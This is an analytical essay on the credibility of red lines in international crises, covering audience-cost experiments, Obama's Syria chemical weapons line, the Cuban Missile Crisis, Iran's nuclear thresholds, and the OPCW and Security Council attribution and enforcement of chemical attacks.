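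Testing this with real crises is difficult. Leaders who expect voters to punish a bluff will not bluff, so the cases that would show the punishment mostly never happen. Michael Tomz therefore used a survey experiment, reported in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007). He asked about 1,100 American adults to consider a country invading its neighbor, and randomly varied the president's response. In one version the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In another he threatened to push the invaders out with military force, but sent no troops when they kept going. The invader won in both versions, so only the president's words could explain a difference in how respondents reacted.

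Among people who read about the empty threat, 49 percent disapproved of the president, compared with 33 percent of those who read that he had stayed out. Tomz measures the audience cost as this 16-point difference. It grew when the president in the story had escalated further before giving up, for example by sending troops to the region. Politically active respondents reacted at least as strongly as the rest. Tomz also found preliminary evidence that people objected because they cared about the reputation of the country or its leader. If so, H partly depends on the public's belief in R.

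The 16 points may include more than dislike of broken promises. Kertzer and Ryan Brutger argued in *Decomposing Audience Costs* (2016) that some people disapprove of the president for threatening force at all. Tomz compared an empty threat with no threat, so his figure includes that disapproval. To separate the two, one also has to ask about a president who threatens force and follows through, because people who object to the threat itself will disapprove of him even though he kept his word. Kertzer and Brutger concluded that earlier experiments may have overstated how much people care about inconsistency, and that the size of the cost depends heavily on who the leader's supporters are.

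Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, went back to real crises after 1945, including Suez, the Iranian hostage crisis and Cuba, and found hardly any sign of the mechanism. They give four reasons:

- Leaders rarely make threats that bind them, because they want to keep their options open.
- Voters care more about whether a policy turns out well than about whether it matches what the leader said.
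- Voters who worry about national honor will do so whether or not the leader made an explicit threat.
- Authoritarian leaders on the receiving end do not understand democratic politics in the way the theory requires.

They found no case in which a public that opposed using force punished its leader for failing to use it. Where voters did punish a retreat, they had usually wanted a hard line before the leader made any threat, so it is hard to say whether they minded the broken promise or the soft policy. Marc Trachtenberg's *Audience Costs* (2012) examined a dozen great-power crises and similarly found little evidence that the mechanism had decided any of them.

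Obama's conduct in 2013 is closer to Snyder and Borghard's description than to Fearon's. Snyder and Borghard list ways leaders escape a threat, such as claiming to have carried it out through some minor action or arguing that a concession has removed the need to act. Obama used the first in June, when he announced military support for the opposition, and the second in September. A Pew Research Center poll that month found 67 percent of Americans in favor of his decision to hold off and pursue diplomacy. According to an overview from the Modern War Institute at West Point, people in some survey experiments likewise did not punish a leader who could plausibly explain backing down.

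Tomz's experiment and the historical studies contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Tomz showed that people dislike an empty threat when everything else is equal. In a real crisis it seldom is, because the leader chose vague words, the opposition had its own view of the war and the outcome gave voters something else to judge. The public's penalty for an empty threat is probably real, but it is usually small and leaders can reduce it further, so a target would be unwise to rely on it.

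Threats may also bind the people who make them through anger. *Credible Threats* (2025), a laboratory study of bargaining, compared pairs of players in which one could send a message with pairs in which neither could. Threats changed what the players expected to receive, led to more punishment at the punisher's own expense, and deterred the other player from taking advantage. The researchers attribute this to anger at disappointed expectations. Audience costs cannot explain it, because no voters were watching. It is uncertain how far the result applies to a president, who has advisers and weeks to cool down.

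### What observers infer from a public threat

These accounts leave open how people weigh the evidence when they have all of it. Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo (2019), in *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?*, studied this with a conjoint experiment, which varies many features of a case at random and measures how much each one shifts people's judgment. Ordinary Americans compared countries in a dispute and judged which was more likely to stand firm. They gave a good deal of weight to military capabilities, the stakes, signals sent during the dispute and the country's past behavior. The researchers call them "intuitive deterrence theorists" because they used nearly all the kinds of evidence that deterrence theorists recommend.

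The signal is the most relevant of these to red lines. A related experiment by the same researchers tested two kinds of signal on members of the Israeli parliament: threats that would embarrass a leader who failed to carry them out, and costly steps such as mobilizing troops. Both made the lawmakers think a country was more resolved. The effect varied a lot among lawmakers and depended more on their general outlook on foreign policy than on their political or military experience. A red line that persuades one target may therefore not persuade another.

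Both groups also judged democracies less resolved than autocracies, the opposite of what one would expect from Fearon's argument. If foreign leaders think the same way, a democratic declarer gets no extra credibility from its voters and may start at a disadvantage. But both groups were judging hypothetical countries and had nothing to lose. In an experiment that Kertzer and three colleagues published in 2025, small groups initially rated an adversary's resolve higher than individuals did, then changed their minds less when they received new information. A government that decides by committee may hardly react to a red line that contradicts its first impression.

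### Whether Syria led to Crimea

Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in late February and March 2014, about six months after the United States held back from striking Syria. Within days, Senator John McCain blamed Obama's "feckless" foreign policy. Critics of the 2013 decision have often argued since then that it encouraged the seizure. The reputation account gives this claim some support, because Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that a country's record affects whether a challenge begins.

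Strong evidence that Syria influenced Russia's decision to seize Crimea would be a record of a participant in the Russian discussions lowering his estimate of the American response because of Syria. A Russian plan for Crimea that Moscow had shelved before September 2013 and revived afterwards would also help. Neither is public. Putin said in a 2015 Russian television film that he ordered the operation at the end of an all-night meeting on 22 and 23 February 2014, just after Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych, fled Kyiv. He also said he had been ready to put Russia's nuclear forces on alert. He may have been boasting, but if he had concluded from Syria that Washington would do nothing, he would hardly have needed that precaution.

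Russia's earlier conduct is another way to check the claim, because Russia acted in much the same way against a neighbor before the United States left its red line in Syria unenforced. In August 2008 it fought a short war with Georgia and kept troops in two breakaway regions. The American president was then George W. Bush, who had invaded two countries and had no reputation for empty threats. Obama made this argument to The Atlantic in 2016, and although he was not a neutral source, the dates are right.

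Each side's interests at the time explain Russia's seizure of Crimea well without Syria. Russia had its Black Sea Fleet and thousands of troops there, and a hostile government had just taken power in Kyiv. The United States had no treaty obligation to defend Ukraine and had never threatened to fight for it. On 28 February, the day after armed men had seized the Crimean parliament, Obama warned that "there will be costs", and he followed through with sanctions. To deter Putin, a strike on Damascus would have had to convince him that the United States might go to war over Crimea, and it is not clear why he would have drawn that conclusion.

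The 2013 decision not to strike Syria may still have made Putin somewhat more confident, but nobody has produced direct evidence that it did. Russia had already invaded Georgia in 2008, which suggests it didn't need that encouragement to seize Crimea. People who present Crimea as a result of the 2013 decision are therefore guessing.

### The window of credibility

Dan Altman's later study of the Cuban Missile Crisis examines two popular beliefs about red lines: that failing to punish a crossing damages credibility, and that a line must be unambiguous to deter. Altman used declassified American and Soviet records to trace eleven red lines through the crisis. He amends both beliefs without rejecting either.

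On 4 September 1962, after weeks of reports about Soviet arms shipments to Cuba, Kennedy said in a public statement that there was no evidence of Soviet-bloc combat forces, offensive ground-to-ground missiles or several other things there, and that if it were otherwise "the gravest issues would arise". Khrushchev had decided months earlier to send nuclear missiles, and the first were already at sea. Kennedy's speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, later said that the president had drawn the line where he thought the Soviets would not go. Hellman (2022) notes in *CMC at 60* that Kennedy and Khrushchev both drew lines that month which later limited their options. When Kennedy learned of the missiles on 16 October, he told his advisers that he should have said in September "that we don't care", but that doing nothing after the warning would increase the risks.

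Altman's central idea is that a crossing briefly gives the declarer an advantage. The violator knows that the declarer now has a reason to retaliate, if only to protect its credibility, but not whether the declarer will do so. The violator therefore fears retaliation more than it will later. Altman calls this period the window of credibility. A declarer that moves quickly can offer not to retaliate in exchange for a concession. If it waits, the violator becomes more confident with each week that passes without retaliation, and the offer loses its value.

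The Syrian stockpile example from the previous section shows the effect of delay. Avoiding a strike was worth 8 to Assad, so he gave up a stockpile worth 5. If several weeks pass and he halves his estimate of the chance of a strike, avoiding it is worth only 4, so he keeps the stockpile. The declarer could still carry out the same strike, but can no longer get the stockpile in return for holding back.

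Khrushchev had little reason to expect retaliation over the Soviet missiles in Cuba until he learned that Kennedy knew about them. The missiles had arrived in September, and for about a month the Soviet leadership believed they were still secret. On 22 October Kennedy announced the discovery on television, together with a naval blockade that he called a quarantine. The Soviet leadership met that night, fearing an invasion of Cuba, and ordered ships carrying more missiles to turn back. Six days after the speech, Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles from Cuba. Kennedy had not bombed them, and he promised publicly not to invade Cuba and secretly to withdraw the American Jupiter missiles from Turkey. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* puts the number of Jupiters in Turkey at fifteen.

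On 27 October, a Soviet crew in Cuba shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance plane and killed the pilot. Kennedy's advisers had agreed earlier that the United States would attack the missile site responsible, but he held back. That evening his brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the president was under strong pressure to order return fire, and pressed for an answer on the missiles by the next day. Khrushchev's son Sergei wrote that the shootdown was the moment when his father felt he was losing control. Altman notes that Khrushchev gave it less weight in his memoirs, so the evidence that it was decisive is mixed.

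Kennedy's warning against missiles in Cuba also covered combat forces, and it threatened the same consequence for both. The Soviet Union sent about 41,000 troops, many more than American intelligence estimated at the time. The United States did not use force over them or make their departure a condition of ending the crisis. Most of them eventually left, but Altman attributes this more to worsening relations between Moscow and Fidel Castro than to American threats. The United States got the missiles out because it demanded their removal while the Soviet leaders were still afraid.

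Altman's argument depends on the violator expecting the declarer to care about its reputation. The violator only has to think the declarer believes in reputations, whether or not they form the way politicians suppose. The argument also suggests a limit on how often a declarer can use the window, because a target that has learned it can avoid retaliation by making concessions will factor them into its decision to cross. It may even cross in order to have something to bargain with. Altman accepts that violators often consider the risk of retaliation beforehand, but he thinks they may still make concessions under pressure after crossing.

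One crisis between nuclear powers is weak evidence for a general rule. Altman does not claim that the window alone ended the crisis, and he counts American brinkmanship and the Jupiter concession among the causes. He also suspects that fear of nuclear war makes leaders enforce their lines less aggressively. The pattern may therefore be weaker where a strike carries little risk and the declarer has less reason to bargain.

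### Clear demands and vague consequences

Altman's other amendment is that a red line can be clear about the forbidden act and vague about the response, or the reverse, whereas commentators usually ask only whether it is clear. In his first September statement, Kennedy was specific about missiles but said almost nothing about what would follow. In his second, on 13 September, he promised only that the United States would do "whatever must be done". The North Atlantic Treaty likewise specifies an armed attack on a member as the trigger, but obliges each of the others only to take such action as it deems necessary. Altman argues that declarers often choose to be clear about the act and vague about the response because this serves them best.

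A vague demand invites the gray-area advances that Altman described in his earlier work, and it can mislead a target that would have obeyed a clear demand. An unclear consequence gives the target no such room to advance, and it leaves the declarer free to choose a response that suits the circumstances. It also prevents the target from working out exactly what would follow a crossing and deciding to accept it. Guzansky argues similarly, drawing on American and Israeli red lines toward Iran and Syria. He finds that inflexible lines let the adversary decide when the declarer will act, while a line that leaves the timing and intensity of the response open can still deter if it is not a bluff.

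Data on economic sanctions between 1971 and 2000, collected by Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and Valentin Krustev, show a similar pattern. Senders were specific about their demands in 74 percent of threats, and these threats succeeded more often. They were specific about the consequences in only 47 percent. Altman calls this evidence suggestive. It does not prove that specific demands make threats more effective, because governments may find it easier to be specific when they want something small, and small demands are easier to meet.

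Kennedy himself departed from the pattern once. In his speech of 22 October, he said that any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western Hemisphere would count as a Soviet attack on the United States, "requiring a full retaliatory response upon the Soviet Union". Isegoria's *Nations have been known to bluff* reproduces Schelling's discussion of this passage. Kennedy made both the demand and the consequence explicit. He gave up little flexibility, since a nuclear attack would have left him few other choices. He also gave Moscow a strong reason to keep its crews in Cuba from launching a missile without orders, which a vaguer threat might have done less to prevent.

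Vagueness about the response lowers H, because a leader who never said what he would do can present almost any action as following through. A target that understands this may expect a mild response. Vagueness gives the declarer more freedom but makes the threat less binding, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the target already believes the threat. Those setting an AI limit would face the same choice, but the two forms of limit differ mainly in how clear the demand is, and either could leave the response unspecified.

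Obama's red line of August 2012 was vague about both what it forbade and how the United States would respond. By Altman's reasoning, the damage came mostly from the vague demand. If Obama had forbidden any use of chemical weapons, even while saying no more about the response, Syrian commanders could not have hoped to be safe by using only a small amount.

### The September 2013 deal as a test

The Syrian agreement looks at first like a clear example of the window. Within four weeks of the Ghouta attack, while he still had reason to fear a strike, Assad agreed to give up his declared arsenal in return for not being bombed.

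But in Altman's account the declarer must move quickly, and Obama slowed down. His decision to go to Congress added at least a week, and each senator who came out against a strike probably made one less likely. Kerry's remark to a reporter was hardly a planned offer, although Obama said afterwards that he had discussed the idea with Putin at the St Petersburg summit. Had Congress voted first and refused, Assad would have had little reason to hand over anything. The deal fits the mechanism Altman describes, but it is poor evidence that Obama used that mechanism on purpose.

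Because a target's fear fades, a declarer should ask for concessions that the target can deliver quickly and cannot easily take back. The removal of Syria's declared chemicals largely met that test, as had the removal of Soviet missiles from Cuba, but a promise to stop using gas did not.

The chlorine attacks of April 2014 gave governments another chance to demand a concession from Assad, who could not yet know whether Washington would treat chlorine as it had treated sarin. They asked for an investigation instead. In August 2016, more than two years later, UN-mandated investigators attributed one of the April attacks, on the village of Talmenes, to the Syrian government.

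## Establishing that a line has been crossed

Those who declare a red line need proof of a violation quickly if they want to bargain while the violator is still afraid. If they also want partners, the partners have to accept that proof. Before the British vote on Syria in August 2013, the government gave Parliament a letter in which its senior intelligence officials judged it highly likely that Syrian forces were responsible for the chemical attack on Ghouta. The government still lost the vote. Many members brought up Iraq, which the United States and Britain had invaded ten years earlier over weapons that turned out not to exist.

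A government acting alone only has to convince itself that a line has been crossed. Trump relied on American intelligence when he ordered the strike on Shayrat. But a group of states needs a finding that most of its members trust. Some forbidden acts are much easier to prove than others.

### Two red lines for Iran

Obama's red line for Iran was a nuclear weapon. Netanyahu drew his earlier, at enough enriched uranium for one bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, calls that amount a "significant quantity", about 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent. After Netanyahu's speech at the United Nations in September 2012, Israeli officials indicated that his line meant 240 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 percent. Hymans and Gratias (2013) estimate in *Iran and the Nuclear Threshold* that with that stock, Iran would be one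 to two months away from a significant quantity if everything went according to plan.

Inspectors could measure what Netanyahu's line forbade. They visited Iran's declared enrichment plants to weigh and sample the uranium, and the IAEA reported the totals every few months. They could measure much less of what Obama's line forbade, because they did not track work on the warhead itself. Robert Gates, defense secretary under both George W. Bush and Obama, asked what would happen if Iran went right up to the threshold and stopped: "how do you tell that they have not assembled?"

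Hymans and Gratias argue that outsiders would learn Iran had a nuclear weapon when it tested one. They count ten states that have acquired nuclear weapons, of which only one, Israel, almost certainly put them into service without testing first. Israel had data from French tests, an American government willing to keep quiet, and no nuclear rival in the region to deter. None of these conditions applied to Iran, which also habitually tested its missiles before deploying them. A worldwide network of sensors would detect a nuclear explosion, so they conclude that other governments can reasonably assume Iran has no bomb as long as it has not tested one.

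They also argue that a stock of nuclear material is poor evidence that a country has built a weapon. In the early 1990s American officials concluded from estimates of North Korea's plutonium that it had probably built one or two bombs. When North Korea first tested a bomb, in 2006, it fizzled. Japan has enough material for thousands of bombs but hasn't built any.

In *Red Lines and Green Lights*, Lebovic (2016) accepts much of this argument but finds a serious weakness in waiting for a test. Before testing, Iran could build up its stock and hide it in many places, perhaps along with several finished devices. An attacker would then have far more targets to hit, in a country that had just shown it had a working bomb. In terms of the earlier model, a test raises the chance of establishing a crossing (e) to nearly 1 but lowers the chance that anyone acts on it (a).

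### When the measure drifts from the danger

Netanyahu's line gave earlier warning, but the number he chose was only a stand-in for the danger, which was how quickly Iran could make a bomb. That depends on more than the stock. If W is the enrichment work still needed to turn the stock into bomb material, n the number of centrifuges and s the work each one does in a month, the time Iran needs in months is

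T = W / (n × s)

Suppose Iran holds 240 kilograms of enriched uranium and needs two months to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb. If it doubles its centrifuges without changing the stockpile, it needs only one month, but an inspector who monitored only the stockpile would report no change.

Iran kept its stock of 20 percent enriched uranium below the Israeli threshold, partly by converting some of it into a form meant for reactor fuel, but it kept installing centrifuges. By the interim agreement of November 2013 it had almost 20,000, up from a couple of hundred a dozen years earlier. Lebovic points out that adding centrifuges to make low-enriched uranium was at least as dangerous as enlarging the 20 percent stock, since they could eventually supply a large arsenal. He also warns that an explicit line lets the target know how close it can safely come. Altman and Miller developed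 a theory of how states exploit this in nuclear disputes, based on the premise that every possible line, whether drawn at enrichment, a test or a finished weapon, has its own weaknesses.

A stand-in can also make a harmless state look dangerous. By several measures, Japan and South Korea were closer to a bomb than Iran, yet nobody threatened to attack them. Lebovic thinks this shows that governments were really disagreeing about Iran's intentions, and that arguing over kilograms and centrifuges distracted everyone from that more important question. Governments that thought Iran would use a bomb to threaten its neighbors wanted an early line, while those that thought it had little use for one preferred a late or vague line. Israel also wanted an early line because its air force was less able than the American one to destroy deeply buried sites.

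This convincingly explains why the two governments chose different lines, but it offers little help to anyone who has to write a limit, because intentions are even harder to establish than the existence of a hidden warhead. In Lebovic's own account of Iraq, for example, American intelligence agencies interpreted the evidence on the assumption that Saddam Hussein had never destroyed his illegal weapons, and the lack of access made the threat look larger than it was. A measurable limit can also be wrong, but in ways that outsiders can check.

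Iran eventually went far beyond Netanyahu's amount. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026), the IAEA put Iran's stock of uranium enriched up to 60 percent at 972 pounds, or about 440 kilograms. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said this could be enough for ten bombs if Iran decided to build them, but did not mean that it had one. In a February 2024 television interview quoted by the Carnegie Endowment, Ali Akbar Salehi, the former head of Iran's atomic energy organization, compared the country's work to a car. He said Iran had made the engine and the gearbox, and that each served its own purpose.

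For several years, Iran had crossed Netanyahu's line but, as far as anyone has shown, not Obama's. According to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026), such a position may lead adversaries to hold back for fear that Iran would rush to build a bomb, or to attack before it can. Israel and the United States attacked in June 2025.

### The board's finding of June 2025

On 12 June 2025, the day before Israel began bombing, the IAEA's board of governors found Iran in breach of its obligations for the first time in 20 years. AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025) reported that 19 of the board's 35 members voted in favor and 11 abstained. China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against, and the other two did not vote.

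In its resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the IAEA's board found that the breach was Iran's repeated failure since 2019 to cooperate over nuclear material at sites it had never declared. This was unrelated to either red line. Inspectors had found traces of processed uranium at the sites, and Iran had offered no technically credible explanation. The agency concluded that three of the sites had belonged to a secret program that Iran ran until the early 2000s. The board mentioned Iran's growing stock of highly enriched uranium as a serious concern, not as a breach. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which Iran has joined, lets members enrich uranium for peaceful purposes and sets no limit on the amount.

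The board therefore had much less to prove than a government enforcing Obama's line. Iran had a duty to account for its nuclear material, so the board had to show only that Iran had failed to do so, not that it had diverted any to a weapon. On diversion, the board found only that the agency was "not able to verify" that there had been none. A duty to account puts the burden of proof on the state, which holds the evidence. But a state can fail to account for old material without being any closer to a bomb, so the finding was weak evidence of the danger that worried Israel and the United States.

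The finding was also slow. The board had passed five resolutions between 2020 and 2024 asking Iran to cooperate. In June 2025 it put off deciding when to report the breach to the Security Council. The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* explains that reporting it required a separate resolution. The board passed that resolution on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions.

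Iran first responded to the finding by announcing another enrichment plant, as Michigan Public's *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility* (2025) reported. Israel must have been preparing its attack long before the vote, so the finding can hardly have triggered it. But the attack greatly affected later findings. Iran has not let inspectors into the damaged sites since, and they have been unable to check the stock of near-weapons-grade uranium. When the board asked about that stock in November 2025, Iran formally canceled an agreement on how inspections would resume, according to Davenport's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2025). Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, complained that other countries had attacked the sites, disrupted the inspections and then used the disruption against Iran.

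Inspectors need access to a country to verify a limit on its stockpile, and bombing the country is likely to end that access. Iran had obstructed inspectors for years before the attack, but now nobody outside Iran can say with confidence how much enriched uranium it has. The sensors that would detect a nuclear test still work because they are in other countries.

### Naming the attacker in Syria

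In Syria, investigators could often establish within weeks that someone had used a chemical weapon, but it was harder to establish who. Lebovic notes that Obama's August 2012 warning left open how certain the United States would have to be and how deeply the Syrian government would have to be involved. These gaps mattered because the government blamed its opponents. According to a Japan Times editorial, it was unclear who was responsible when the first reports came in, and rebels had stolen 200 tons of chlorine from a plant.

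A UN team was already in Damascus to investigate earlier allegations when rockets hit Ghouta. It reached the affected suburbs five days after the attack, took samples and interviewed survivors. On 16 September 2013, less than four weeks after the attack, it reported clear and convincing evidence that the rockets had carried sarin. Its mandate was only to find out whether anyone had used chemical weapons, so it could not say who had. It did publish the type of rocket and the direction some had come from. Western governments took these details as further proof that the Syrian army was responsible, while Russia continued to blame the rebels. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission, which began work in 2014, also had no mandate to say who was responsible.

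The Security Council, with Russia voting in favor, removed the restriction in August 2015 by creating the Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW. The Mechanism could name individuals, groups or governments, but only where the Fact-Finding Mission had already found that a chemical weapon had been used or had probably been used. To name a party, it needed evidence credible and reliable enough to determine that the party was involved. It was not a court, and its findings were not binding.

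The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism began with nine cases. Its *Fourth report* (2016) attributes three attacks to the Syrian armed forces and one to the Islamic State group, and leaves the other five cases unresolved. The investigators had more than 200 interviews and 450 videos to work from, but the security situation kept them from visiting any of the sites. In one unresolved case, at Kafr Zeita in April 2014, they established that Syrian aircraft had bombed the area on the day of the incident. But someone had removed the remains of the device, and the investigators could not rule out that an ordinary bomb had hit chemicals on the ground.

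The Syrian government also withheld evidence. It told investigators from the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism that it had no flight plans for the days in question, but later mentioned in its comments on their findings that a Syrian committee had reviewed flight plans from two of the air bases. The investigators asked for the names of the units involved and had received no reply when they reported in October 2016. They said the government refused to describe its chain of command, citing national security, and they could not confirm who had commanded the helicopter squadrons.

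The Mechanism closed in late 2017 after Russia vetoed its renewal. In June 2018 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 82 to 24 to give the OPCW's staff the job of identifying perpetrators. The Investigation and Identification Team started work a year later. According to its first report (OPCW, 2020), the team names a perpetrator only on "reasonable grounds", meaning evidence that "would allow an ordinarily prudent person to reasonably believe" in that party's involvement. This standard is roughly what the International Criminal Court requires for an arrest warrant, and lower than what it requires for a conviction. The team establishes facts and leaves it to the OPCW's member states to decide whether a country has broken the treaty.

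The table lists the attacks that the two bodies attributed up to January 2026.

| Attack | Investigators | Party named | Finding | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talmenes, April 2014 | Joint Mechanism | Syrian government | August 2016 | 28 |
| Sarmin, March 2015 | Joint Mechanism | Syrian government | August 2016 | 17 |
| Qmenas, March 2015 | Joint Mechanism | Syrian government | October 2016 | 19 |
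| Marea, 21 August 2015 | Joint Mechanism | Islamic State | August 2016 | 12 |
| Marea, 1 September 2015 | OPCW team | Islamic State | February 2024 | 102 |
| Umm Hawsh, September 2016 | Joint Mechanism | Islamic State | October 2017 | 13 |
| Kafr Zeita, October 2016 | OPCW team | Syrian government | January 2026 | 112 |
| Ltamenah, March 2017 (three attacks) | OPCW team | Syrian government | April 2020 | 36 |
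| Khan Shaykhun, April 2017 | Joint Mechanism | Syrian government | October 2017 | 7 |
| Saraqib, February 2018 | OPCW team | Syrian government | April 2021 | 38 |
| Douma, April 2018 | OPCW team | Syrian government | January 2023 | 58 |

Official bodies attributed ten of these attacks to the Syrian government. Schneider and Lütkefend list 328 government attacks over roughly the same period, so the ten amount to about 3 percent of their total. The two researchers accepted weaker evidence, and the official bodies chose to examine only a few cases. Even so, a Syrian commander planning another chlorine attack had little reason to expect an international body to blame his government for it.

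### How Russia contested the findings

Russia disputed both the OPCW's authority to assign blame and the evidence. Sputnik (2020), a Russian state news agency, reported Moscow's position that only the Security Council may assign blame and that the OPCW had exceeded its powers by taking on the task. The Chemical Weapons Convention does have its members refer the gravest cases to the Security Council, but it also lets them make decisions on any question related to the treaty. The OPCW team was also restricted to establishing facts so that it would not act as a judge. If Russia's view prevailed, a permanent member of the Council could stop any international body from blaming it or an ally it chose to protect.

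The objections to the evidence were partly reasonable. Russia criticized the Khan Shaykhun finding because the investigators had never visited the town, and a visit would have made the finding stronger. But the Syrian government later created the same weakness by refusing entry to the OPCW's team, although Resolution 2118 required it to give the OPCW immediate access. After the team reported on the Saraqib attack (summarized in OPCW, 2021), the government called the charge "fabricated", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*.

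Syria and Russia often claimed that rebels had staged the attacks, so the OPCW's team tested that possibility. For the Kafr Zeita attack of October 2016, the OPCW (2026) describes two ways it could have been staged. Someone might have left an old chlorine cylinder at the scene and released gas separately, or there might have been no gas and the patients might have been acting. Specialists examined corrosion inside the cylinder and changes in its paint and brass valve, and simulated more than 40,000 paths it could have taken to where it came to rest. The team concluded that a Syrian helicopter had dropped the cylinder, and found no concrete information to support the former government's account.

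This work made the findings harder to dismiss on their merits, and many governments accepted them. The French Foreign Ministry's *International Partnership against impunity for the use of chemical weapons* (2026), a joint statement by a group of states, welcomed the Kafr Zeita report. There is no sign that the work changed Russia's position. A careful method can persuade undecided governments but is unlikely to persuade one with an ally to protect.

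### What made a finding usable

Most of the delay in these cases came before investigators with the power to name a culprit started work. The Talmenes finding took 28 months, but almost 19 of those passed before the Mechanism was fully operating. The OPCW's team began more than two years after the Ltamenah attacks and then finished in about ten months. Khan Shaykhun was the exception, and by far the quickest attribution in the table, because the Mechanism already existed and only needed the Fact-Finding Mission to confirm the use of sarin. Choosing the investigators in advance also makes it harder for a government to claim that its opponents chose them to reach a particular result.

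Even a standing body can be slow to establish that a line has been crossed. The IAEA had inspectors, a legal mandate and a board that met several times a year, but the board took about six years to declare Iran in breach. It preferred to keep asking Iran for answers, which may have been sensible diplomacy, but it set no deadline after which silence would count against Iran.

Access affects how much investigators can prove. The OPCW's team attributed the Ltamenah attacks without entering Syria, and concluded that such operations happen only on orders from the highest levels of the armed forces, but it could not establish who had given the orders. Damascus first cooperated in 2025, after Assad had fled, when the new government handed over documents about Kafr Zeita. Lebovic notes, however, that closely watching part of a nuclear program can expose a secret one, because the two tend to share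 people, materials and equipment. Even a small chance of detection may deter a cautious government.

Stating the standard of proof in advance makes it harder for either side to change it after the event. In the spring of 2013 Obama could answer each report of sarin by asking for more certainty, because he had never said how much he needed. The OPCW's critics could dispute whether its evidence met the "reasonable grounds" standard, but they knew what the standard was. A higher standard would have reduced the risk of blaming the wrong party but left more cases unresolved. The right standard depends partly on the response, since a mistaken missile strike does more harm than a mistaken demand for an inspection.

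The main weakness of the Syrian investigations was that they were slow. Altman's window of credibility lasts weeks, but the quickest international attribution took almost seven months. The United States, Britain and France struck Syria a week after the Douma attack, but the OPCW (2023) took almost five years to attribute it to the Syrian air force. By the time it did the same for the Kafr Zeita attack, Assad had been out of power for more than a year. The UN team that went to Ghouta was the only international body to report while he still had reason to fear a strike, but its mandate did not allow it to assign blame.

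## Committing a group to respond

In 2013, all fifteen members of the UN Security Council agreed to impose measures if anyone used chemical weapons in Syria. By October 2016, investigators from a body the Council had helped to create had attributed three chlorine attacks to the Syrian government, but the Council never imposed any measures.

A group can fail to act on a proven crossing because each member would rather leave the burden of responding to the others. It can also fail because a member allied to the violator blocks the rest from acting. Agreeing in advance how to share the burden may help with the first problem, but it doesn't keep the violator's ally from blocking a response.

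### Why members leave the work to each other

As an invented example, suppose ten states would each gain 3 from seeing a violation punished, because punishment makes the next violation less likely, and the punishment imposes a total burden of 12. The group would gain 30 for a burden of 12, but a state acting alone would bear 12 to gain 3. If all ten shared the burden equally, each would bear 1.2, and any one of them could avoid that by staying out while the other nine went ahead. Every member can reason this way, so the punishment may never happen.

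The economist Mancur Olson described this problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), but noted that a member with enough at stake will act even if the others don't. If one of the ten states stood to gain 15, it would act alone and the others would benefit without contributing. The missile strikes on Syria looked similar. More than 190 states had joined the treaty that bans chemical weapons, but only one of them fired missiles in 2017 and only three did in 2018. In such a group, a response comes only when the most interested member wants one, and whether the United States wanted one in Syria changed with its president.

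Economic sanctions are harder to organize than a missile strike because they need most of the target's trading partners to take part. A state that stays out keeps its own trade and may also profit by taking over business that the others have given up.

The veto is a further problem in the Security Council. A decision to impose sanctions or authorize force needs nine of the fifteen votes and no vote against from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States, the five permanent members. Any one of the five can therefore block action against a state it wants to protect, including itself.

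### Resolution 2118 and the second vote

In September 2013, the UN Security Council ordered Syria to give up its chemical weapons. In paragraph 21 of Resolution 2118, it also decided to "impose measures under Chapter VII" in response to any breach, including any use of chemical weapons by anyone in Syria (United Nations, *Security Council Requires Scheduled Destruction of Syria's Chemical Weapons*, 2013). Chapter VII of the UN Charter lets the Council order sanctions or authorize force. The Council did not decide which measures it would take, how soon, or how much proof it would need.

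The United States and Russia, which had negotiated the deal, described it differently on the night of the vote. According to the record of the UN Security Council's *7038th meeting* (2013), Kerry said that if the Syrian government failed to act, "there will be consequences". Lavrov said that the resolution did not allow any automatic use of coercive measures, and that violations would have to be "100 per cent proved". Lavrov was right about the procedure, since the Council could impose measures only by passing another resolution. Russia would hardly have voted for a text that let others punish its ally without its consent, so a unanimous vote probably required this weakness.

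Governments that wanted a penalty therefore had to wait for investigators to name a culprit, then draft the penalties and win a vote. On 28 February 2017 Britain, France and the United States proposed freezing the assets of 21 Syrian people, companies and organizations, along with travel bans and an embargo on chlorine and other supplies. The United Nations' *Double Veto Prevents Security Council from Adopting Draft Resolution* gives the result as nine in favor, three against and three abstaining. Nine votes would have been enough to adopt the resolution, but Russia and China voted against it, and as permanent members either could veto it.

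Russia, Syria's ally, complained of "suspicious sources" and said the sponsors were preparing the ground for regime change. Some governments that abstained had more specific complaints. Egypt pointed out that the sponsors had chosen the people and companies on the list, and that the investigators had accused none of them. Ethiopia noted that the investigators claimed to have "sufficient information", which it considered weaker than sufficient evidence. If the Council had agreed in 2013 on a standard of proof and a way of choosing whom to penalize, these governments would have had less to object to, though Russia could still have used its veto.

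Five weeks after the vote, Syrian aircraft dropped sarin on Khan Shaykhun. That October, Russia vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate. Eleven members voted for the extension and two, including Russia, voted against it, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*. Two days later, the investigators blamed the Syrian government for Khan Shaykhun. United Nations records show that the Council failed again in November to agree on an extension, and the mandate ran out.

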